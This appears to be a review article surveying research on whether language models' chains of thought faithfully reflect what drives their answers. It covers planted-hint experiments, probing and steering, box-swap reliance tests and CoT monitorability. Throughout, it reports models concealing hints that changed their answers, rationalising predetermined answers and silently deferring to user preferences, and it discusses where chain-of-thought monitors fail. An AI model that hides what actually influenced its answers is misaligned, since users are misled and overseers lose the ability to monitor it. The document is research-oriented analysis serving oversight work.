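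Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 chains per question, kept the $n$ chains that gave the hinted answer, and counted the $c$ of these that mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions it is then

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. With a professor's opinion as the hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, and the other two models stayed below 0.5. With hints placed in metadata or in black squares marking an option, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the omissions were often a matter of compression.

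The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. If every chain had the same chance of mentioning the professor, about 13% would be enough to produce it, because $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.9$. Users normally see one chain, so on that assumption about seven in eight would not see the professor mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a low disclosure rate does not prove that the rest of the chain is invented. But someone who needs to know about the hint would not learn of it from either an incomplete explanation that omits it or a false one.

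## How often do models' stated reasons match what moved their answers?

When a hint in the question changes a model's answer, the chain of thought mentions the hint in a quarter to nine-tenths of cases, depending on the model, the hint and the judge. Without planted hints, researchers find clear contradictions much less often, in under 1% of question pairs for the most consistent models. Studies of models' internals suggest that on easy questions the answer is often determined before the model writes any reasoning, while on hard questions the reasoning usually contributes to the answer. Researchers therefore disagree about how much to trust the reasoning.

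### Planted hints

Much of this research goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. They wrote prompts in which the right answer to every worked example was in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions and argued for it in detail even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the position of the answers.

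In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young notes that the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that disclosed it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

Other researchers have reported very different figures for R1. Chua and Evans found 59%, and Young found 74.8%, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

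Young's 12 open-weight models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The kind of hint mattered almost as much as the model:

| What the hint told the model | Cases where the answer changed | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
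| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models disclosed hints most often when using them would break a rule. Perhaps such hints lead models to discuss whether using them is proper, while agreeing with a professor seems to need no comment. This pattern helps someone monitoring for misconduct, but not someone who wants a second opinion and needs to know that the model merely deferred to the professor. The two kinds of hint disclosed most often also make up about three-fifths of the cases, which raises the overall disclosure rate to 69.7%. The rate would be about 63% if all five kinds counted equally.

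Young's written hints always pointed to a wrong answer. They changed the model's answer in about a third of the runs, so in roughly one run in ten a model switched to the hinted answer without disclosing the hint.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as models suppressing what they recognise internally. That may be too strong, since a final answer is short and leaves out most of the chain, but the effect on the user is the same.

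More recent models often work as agents that read emails and documents through software tools, and what they read can also influence their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt also contains signs of the user's politics. These signs appear in either the user's message or a tool's output, and they either state the user's preference or imply it, for example through browsing history.

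Gema and colleagues measured how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to fit the answer to the preference, rather than just mentioning the preference. In all 15 models, chains recorded this decision more often when the preference was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often when the prompt stated the preference outright. The difference between the user's message and the tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

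They also measured how often an answer followed the preference without the chain recording the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the chains record the decision in 60% of those, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20%. In every model, the rate was 3 to 21 points higher for preferences that came from tools than for those in the user's message. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the chains less often recorded decisions to follow preferences in the user's message.

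None of these studies tested the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

### Ordinary questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts, since people rarely paste fake answer keys into their questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", so that answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction.

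Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it sometimes argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

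Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this definition, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). For the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the flagged pairs still met the definition when the researchers sampled many more answers.

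Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% isn't directly comparable with the roughly 75% of hints it left out in Chen's test, because the two figures have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including those where no bias had affected the answer. Arcuschin's test also detects only a lean towards yes or no.

The contradictions could also arise because rewording a question leads a model to recall different, sometimes inaccurate, facts and reason faithfully from them. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the model before the reasoning began, but they do not claim to have established causation.

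Mismatches also appear in mathematics. Arcuschin and colleagues found cases where models solving very hard competition problems jumped to the right answer through a plainly illogical step and presented the result as proved. When asked separately about that step, the same model classified it as illogical. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without comment. A careful reader can at least see that something is missing here. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) tested a driving model and found that its planned path carried on in 37.9% of the cases where the written reasoning was that the car would stop.

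### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it starts to write, the reasoning may only justify that answer. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, took the activations of five small chat models at the last token before the chain began. They averaged these separately for questions that the model went on to answer yes and no, and subtracted one average from the other:

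$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

If the activations for a new question point in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$, the probe predicts a yes. On questions about anachronisms, social norms and sport, it predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 (guessing scores 0.5). On logical deduction, where a chain of thought generally improved accuracy most, its AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

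Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}$$

Steering the model with a vector often reversed its answer, and did so more often than adding a random vector of the same size. The reasoning also changed, in one case to include the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the new answer. In other cases, the steered model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

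Cox and colleagues call these answers "pre-committed", but their evidence is weaker than the term suggests. They steered the model at every token after the prompt, so the experiment shows that this direction matters during the reasoning, but not that the answer was fixed beforehand. When they replaced the chain with one supporting the wrong answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions. A model may start out strongly favoring an answer that its chain can still change. Steering also rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

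Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in reasoning models that decide whether to call a software tool. A probe could predict the decision, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the reversed decision.

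Whether a model reaches its answer early in its chain of thought depends heavily on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. At each point in the chain, they predicted the final answer in three ways: by applying a probe to the model's activations, by making the model answer immediately, and by having a second model identify which answer, if any, the chain had reached so far.

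On the recall questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the second model could not tell the answer until much later, so R1's text read as though the answer were still undecided. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the second model's did. A value near zero means that the answer became clear from the text and from the internal state at about the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the hard ones, so the two rates differed even on hard questions.

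Some of the early reasoning was genuine. The model backtracked or reconsidered almost entirely in answers where the probe also registered a large change. But much of the text did not affect the result. Stopping once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also found that models tend to move abruptly from temporary guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step, and then keep writing. They could shorten chains of reasoning by up to 55% with little loss. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), accuracy rose gradually as the chain went on, and fewer than 5% of the runs that ended in a correct answer had that answer after the first step. This seems to contradict the first paper, but the model got only 1.5% of those questions right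 without any reasoning, so it could have settled few of the answers in advance.

### Late steps and borrowed answers

Steps written after the answer is settled should have little influence on it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this by corrupting one step, deleting everything after it, and checking how the model's confidence changed. Let $LD$ be the lead of the right answer over its closest rival, scaled so that models can be compared. Their score is the percentage of that lead which disappears:

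$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

In three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, the influence of reasoning steps on the answer peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Later steps did little or even reduced confidence in the right answer. On school mathematics, the peak came at step five of six, after which a model may have little left to do but state the result. The finding is a reason to discount only the end of a chain.

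Gemma-2-9B's result on a set of logic puzzles was more troubling. It got 99% of them right, but its score was −52.5, meaning that corrupting the chain made it more confident in the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.3 on the same kind of puzzle. A reader of Gemma's chains would have seen sensible logic leading to correct answers, with no sign that the model could answer without it.

Attribution graphs can sometimes show where a step in a model's reasoning came from. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who gave a model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with a cosine of 0.8 and a result of 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, producing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

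In the original 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues wrote that the intermediate steps in this case had little effect on the answer. Their November 2026 revision says only that the hint drove the outcome. The difference matters because the model could have taken 0.8 from the hint and still used it to reach 4. An experimenter who changed the 0.8 might then see the answer change and conclude that the chain was faithful. This single worked example cannot show how often models reason backwards.

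### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues say that a chain of thought does not explain an answer unless someone has checked it against other evidence. They argue that a transformer computes many things in parallel, while text can describe only one line of reasoning at a time. A model asked for the square root of 144 may recall the answer, calculate it and match the question to similar problems, all at the same time. The chain describes at most one of these routes, and removing that route may not change the answer because the others remain.

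The hint experiments and the trigonometry case support this position best, because in both the text leaves out a known cause. The probes support it less directly, because a model can lean towards an answer early and still report its reasons accurately. Barez and colleagues reply to the objection that people rationalise too. They say that others can check a doctor's reasons against documents, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts. In their revised survey of 1,000 papers, 217 have methods or safety arguments that depend on the chain of thought being faithful. The first version counted 244 papers that treated it as a form of interpretability.

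METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks this standard is higher than most safety work needs. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses when a task is too long to complete without writing out steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar view from Levy and colleagues, who see the chain as an "externalized computational state" rather than an attempt to communicate. If that is right, the chain should be most informative when the model needs it to complete the task.

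METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues they could decipher only by writing out some steps. One clue was a fake record of a software change that set the expected answer to the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues this difficult, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

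That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. Under METR's relaxed definition, this chain is faithful because it contains the calculation, even though it gives a false source for it. When METR required the chain to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues.

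METR then tested whether another model, OpenAI's o3, could detect from the chain of thought that a clue had been used. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did about as well on easy clues, which the models often failed to mention. These figures are impressive, but if only one run in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the runs o3 flagged would be false alarms. The very hard mathematics problems may also have made detection easier, because a correct answer looks suspicious when no derivation leads to it. A question about Jordan's motives needs no derivation, so a made-up reason would leave no such gap.

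Gema and colleagues' results suggest that this second qualification matters. They had GPT-5.6-Luna read both the chain and the answer and judge whether models had fitted their answers to a user's preferences. It reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.73. Including the chain raised the AUROC by at most 0.019 when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. METR's experiment is good evidence that chains reveal calculations a model had to write down, but much weaker evidence that they reveal deference or bias.

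Emmons and colleagues (2025) explain the difference by separating chains that rationalise from chains that compute. A chain rationalises when the model writes a justification for an answer it already has, and computes when the model needs the writing to reach an answer. In their tests on Gemini models, simple hints often changed the answer without appearing in the chain. When a hint required calculation, the models rarely used it without writing out the calculation. Boppana and colleagues' results fit this distinction, as does Cox and colleagues' finding that probes were weaker on logical deduction.

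Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. A complex hint might, for example, number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, which is C. With simple hints, models silently chose the hinted answer more often than they would have without a hint, by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points. Dhoot adds that the experiment cannot show whether the models were unable to use complex hints silently or were just less inclined to use them.

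Even a chain that computes can leave out what started the computation, and Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis shows how much this depends on the hint. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the chain written without the hint, $c_h$ the chain written with it, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the old chain, and the indirect effect removes the hint but uses the new chain:

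$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

Zaman and Srivastava applied this to chains that never mentioned the hint. In the three small models they tested, a hint placed in metadata affected the answer mostly directly rather than through the chain, which suggests that the chain was a rationalisation. When the hint was a set of black squares marking an option, most of its effect went through the chain, so the chain was part of the computation in Emmons's sense, even though it didn't mention the squares.

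No one can tell from the task alone which kind of chain a model will write. Dhoot measured how much each model needed a chain to decipher each type of hint. Most needed one to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Nearly all could solve short elimination puzzles without one, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b could not. When models could have used a hint without writing a chain, they still usually mentioned it, and no combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%. Dhoot finds this encouraging but warns that a model that explains itself without needing to could lose the habit in later training.

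## Do larger models rely on their written reasoning more or less?

Larger models tend to rely less on their chain of thought when they could get the answer without writing anything, but they follow their written steps closely when the task is too long to do without them. Disclosure is separate from reliance and doesn't consistently improve or worsen with size. If reliance fell on all tasks as models improved, anyone who wanted faithful reasoning would have to use a weaker model and give up significant capability.

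### The evidence that larger models rely less

Lanham and colleagues also compared their 175-billion-parameter model with smaller ones from the same series, the smallest with 810 million parameters. They asked each question with and without a chain of thought and counted how often the answer changed, rather than repeating all their edits. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight sets of questions, and more often than every other size on six of those. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smallest models could not make use of a chain of thought, since writing one barely raised their accuracy.

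They then controlled the difficulty directly by giving the models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The written reasoning changed the answer less often for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a model less capable than the best available, especially for easy tasks.

This measure also depends on accuracy, though. A model that is right both with and without a chain gives the same answer both times, so high accuracy limits how often its answer can change. The largest model got 96% of the easy science questions right with a chain and 96% without one, so at least 92% of its answers had to match, however it used its chain.

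Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They too found that reliance fell with size once models were capable enough, from about 1 billion parameters in one family and from the smallest model tested, with 7 billion, in another. But they noticed that weak models often favour one letter, such as A, whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without a chain out of habit. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options into a new order $\tilde{x}$ and counted how often the model still chose the same letter:

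$$S = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{NoCoT}(x) = \text{CoT}(x)\big], \qquad N = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{NoCoT}(x) = \text{NoCoT}(\tilde{x})\big]$$

$S$ is the original measure of unfaithfulness on a set of questions $D$, and $S/N$ is the corrected one. After the correction, the weak models looked much less unfaithful compared with the capable ones. Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variance in the corrected score ($R^2 = 0.74$), compared with 2.5% in the original. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure may reflect accuracy more than faithfulness.

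Some of that correlation probably comes from the correction itself. A model that always picks A has an $S$ and an $N$ of 1, so it scores 1. A model that always answers correctly, with or without its chain, also has an $S$ of 1, but its letter changes when the correct option moves. With four options, it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so it scores about 4. The correction therefore raises the scores of accurate models whether or not they use their chains. Bentham and colleagues are still right that this measure should not be used to judge faithfulness, since a model's reasoning is not less faithful just because the model could have answered without it.

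### The box-swap experiment

A better test would use a task that models cannot do without writing out their steps, and in which each step has an agreed correct answer. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) uses such a task. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the contents of all four boxes after each swap. The starting arrangement and the list of swaps determine every later arrangement, so a program can check each line. The question about Jordan can't be checked this way, because it is unclear what should follow from an altered sentence about Jordan's motives.

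Xin takes the beginning of a solution, replaces the last arrangement in it with a different valid one, and lets the model continue. Here is an example with three swaps and an edit at the second:

| | Correct chain | Edited chain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | **D C A B** (inserted) |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |

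A model that relies on its chain applies the last swap to the inserted line and answers D C B A. Xin counts this as following the edit. If the model answers B C D A, it has ignored the inserted line and worked from the original question, which Xin calls a repair. Any other arrangement is a mistake. A guess has a 1 in 24 (4.2%) chance of being right.

Xin ran 1,800 problems on each of 25 open-weight models. (The 25 include eight snapshots of two OLMo 2 models and, it appears, a compressed copy of another model, so there are fewer distinct models than the number suggests.) These are the results for some of the models that had received further training after pretraining:

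| Model | Steps right up to the edit point | Followed the edit | Followed the edit, where steps were right | Right without written steps, four or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.2% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3.9% |
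| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 72.5% | 75.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 5.0% |

Counting the versions of Qwen3 without the further training, the share of answers that followed the edit rose from 16–18% in the smallest models to 97–100% in the largest. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, the further training changed reliance by less than 3 percentage points. Without written steps, every capable model performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps, so these models needed the steps.

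Across all 25 models, following the edit correlated at 0.99 with getting the steps right. This is partly automatic, because a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an edit forward either. Xin therefore looked only at problems where the model's own steps were right up to the edit. Among the 12 models that got at least half of these steps right, reliance still rose with size (rank correlation of 0.80). Xin concludes that a small model's answer depends less on its steps even when the steps are right.

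That conclusion goes too far, because a model can get the first steps right and still lose track later. On 24-swap problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 without further training got 53% of its opening steps right but only 3% of its final answers. A model that ignored its chain would return to the correct arrangement after an edit, but small models that didn't follow an edit rarely did. In the smallest Qwen3, 77% of edited runs ended in an arrangement that was neither correct nor consistent with the edit, and only 4% returned to the correct one. No model did so in more than 6% of edited runs. The small models may have relied on their chains as much as the large ones but made more mistakes. It would be fairer to count only problems that the model solved correctly to the end when its chain wasn't edited.

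The result for the large models is solid but narrow. Xin used one artificial task and one kind of edit, with Qwen3's longer reasoning mode turned off. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the best were already close to 100%, so the experiment cannot show what happens in larger ones.

Bentham and colleagues found that more accurate models appeared to rely less on their chains of thought, but in the box-swap experiment more accurate models relied on them more. Xin nevertheless presents the 0.99 figure as a sharper version of the earlier link between reliance and accuracy.

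### Why larger models also ignore more errors

Results on school mathematics appear to show the opposite. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, asked 13 models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters, to finish partial solutions to word problems. In one problem, a gamer joins nine groups of four other players, and the partial solution gives 9 × 4 as 15. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy after errors like this, and large models lost much less. Changes of unit, such as minutes into seconds, still lowered mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%.

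The difference is how easily a model can recover the right value. The numbers 9 and 4 are still in the question, so a capable model can multiply them again. To recover from a wrong arrangement of boxes, it would have to redo every swap from the start without writing anything. Xin argues that resistance to local errors and reliance on the written state are distinct, so both can increase with model size. But a model that uses 36 after a line that gives 15, without writing the correction, is not relying on that line, and the chain will mislead a reader who checks it about where the answer came from.

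Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested directly how much this depends on difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often two models then gave a wrong answer:

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B, normal accuracy | Gemma-2-9B, wrong after the edit | Llama-3.1-8B, normal accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong after the edit |
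|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% |

Both models followed wrong steps more often on harder questions, and the weaker model followed them more often on every set. On school mathematics, Gemma mostly reached the right answer without commenting on the error. Jia and Mu's own labels gave a figure of 44% for the hardest puzzles, which is probably too high. Two people who checked a random sample put it at 24%, though the three sets stayed in the same order.

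Gemma's results on the 29 MMLU subjects are stronger evidence, because every subject had four-option questions and the same kinds of edits. The rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. But questions about facts mostly need recall, not a long calculation, so Gemma may have followed the inserted claim because it was unsure of the fact rather than because it needed the chain as working memory.

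Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of edit, but the kind of edit mattered more than those figures suggest. On the same multi-step arithmetic, a changed number led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, while a false claim in words did so in only 18.6%. Training also matters, as a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong steps in only 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the set.

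### How the results fit together

Suppose a model gets steadily better at one task. At first it can't carry out the steps reliably, so writing them helps little, and the effect of editing them is hard to distinguish from that of its other mistakes. Later it can carry out each step but can't skip any, and its answer follows the written steps even when they contain errors. Eventually it can get the answer without writing the steps, and it starts to ignore errors in them. On a harder task, the same stages occur at higher levels of ability.

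Each experiment covered part of this pattern. The box-swap models were still learning to carry out the steps, and the answers of the larger ones had begun to follow the chain. The larger models in *Fragile Thoughts* could already recompute a wrong result. Lanham and colleagues tested a wide enough range of sizes to find that reliance rose and then fell, peaking at 13 billion parameters on most of their questions. The account also fits the contrast Boppana and colleagues found between easy and hard questions in R1.

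When Bentham and colleagues repeated the addition test with Llama 2, reliance on written reasoning peaked at 13 billion parameters for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. If this explanation is right, the peak should come at a larger model size for the harder three-digit sums. But they tested only three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), so they could easily have missed a shift.

For current models too, task difficulty only partly explains how much they rely on their written reasoning. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted single sentences from the reasoning of 16 leading models, most general-purpose ones changed their answers less than 18% of the time on easy tasks, as one would expect of strong models on easy questions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer 54% of the time on school mathematics, although it got 92% of those problems right.

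### Size and disclosure

A model that needs its chain may still leave out what influenced it, so these results don't show whether larger models disclose more. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to exam questions, such as a user's opinion, and had a second model read the chain and predict what the answer would have been without the cue. Their score, called the G-mean, combines the share of influenced answers that this monitor caught (TPR) with the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flagged (FPR):

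$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

Before the training that gives the paper its title, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both scored 35%, which would mean catching only about one influenced answer in eight if the monitor never raised a false alarm. The larger model has nearly 60 times as many parameters, but its reasoning was no better at revealing what had influenced its answers. Qwen3-30B mentioned cues more often than the largest model, but its reasoning also more often credited a cue that had made no difference. Young's experiment with 12 open-weight models similarly found that a model's family and training method predicted disclosure better than its size did.

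*MonitorBench* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, tests monitorability more broadly. According to Xin's summary, more capable models tended to be less monitorable, but monitoring worked better when the deciding factor had shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer. The second finding fits the distinction Emmons and colleagues drew between reasoning that computes an answer and reasoning that rationalises one.

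Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, by inserting single words into common-sense questions. Within each family, larger models were better at mentioning the inserted words that mattered and leaving out those that didn't. Faithfulness also rose with accuracy on every measure they used.

But these questions may favour capable models. In one, a teacher warns her students in a museum, and Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether she wants the class to enjoy the trip. It answered that the text left this open. When "enjoy" was changed to "exultantly enjoy", it answered that the text contradicted the statement, and its explanation cited the added word. "Exultantly" is a good reason to change the answer, so a model that reads and explains well will naturally mention it. A professor's opinion is harder to fit into an argument for the answer. Siegel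 and colleagues similarly note that on such tasks an accurate model probably faces no conflict between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. They warn that the trend may not hold when people would disapprove of a model's real reasons.

### More samples instead of more parameters

Developers can also use more computation by sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most common one. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on four models with 100 school mathematics problems. Mehta counted a model's written reasoning as faithful if the model gave a different answer when asked for the answer alone. With five samples instead of one, GPT-5.2's faithfulness score fell from 0.54 to 0.51 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.26 to 0.21, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0.27 to 0.89.

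The samples are independent, so the number of chains the model writes doesn't affect any one of them, and the average score should stay about the same however many there are. Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to reason several times, but a fault in the measurement is a more likely explanation for a jump this large. Voting can make the final answer more accurate, but it can't make any individual chain more faithful.

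### A boundary that moves

If a model's reliance on written reasoning depends on what it can do without it, that reliance will change as the model's ability grows. The box-swap experiment shows the start of this change. Among the Qwen3 models with further training, accuracy without written steps on problems with only two swaps rose from 9% in the smallest to 58% in the largest. Xin expects reliance on such short chains to fall eventually.

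Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task leading models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. According to METR, the length they can complete with written reasoning has doubled every few months. So models will tend to become able to do any particular task without written reasoning, even as the gap widens between the longest tasks they can do with it and without it. A new model's chain of thought will probably matter less on the work given to the old model, but its answers may still depend on what it writes when the work is longer and harder.

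## Does training for capability make reasoning less faithful?

The effect depends on the stage of training. Pretraining makes models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so fewer of their answers need a chain of thought. Rewards for correct answers have made chains easier to monitor in some experiments and less faithful in others. Rewards based on the text of the chain pose a greater risk to faithfulness. These were laboratory questions until September 2026, when OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra prompted a public argument about them in a leading commercial model.

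### Pretraining and architecture

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model, and developers judge it partly by its perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

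A model that gave a probability of one quarter to each token that actually came next would have a perplexity of 4, the same as a uniform distribution over four tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 10 November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect how well a model reasons without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) and how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains (controllability). Lower perplexity in the base model and some changes of architecture improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales them up.

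The link between perplexity and no-CoT capability is unsurprising, because during pretraining the model must predict each token in a single pass. Suppose a text says that a shop sold 17 boxes of 12 eggs, 204 eggs in all. The model will predict "204" better if it can multiply 17 by 12 within that pass, without writing out the steps. Getting better at predicting tokens like this one therefore means getting better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

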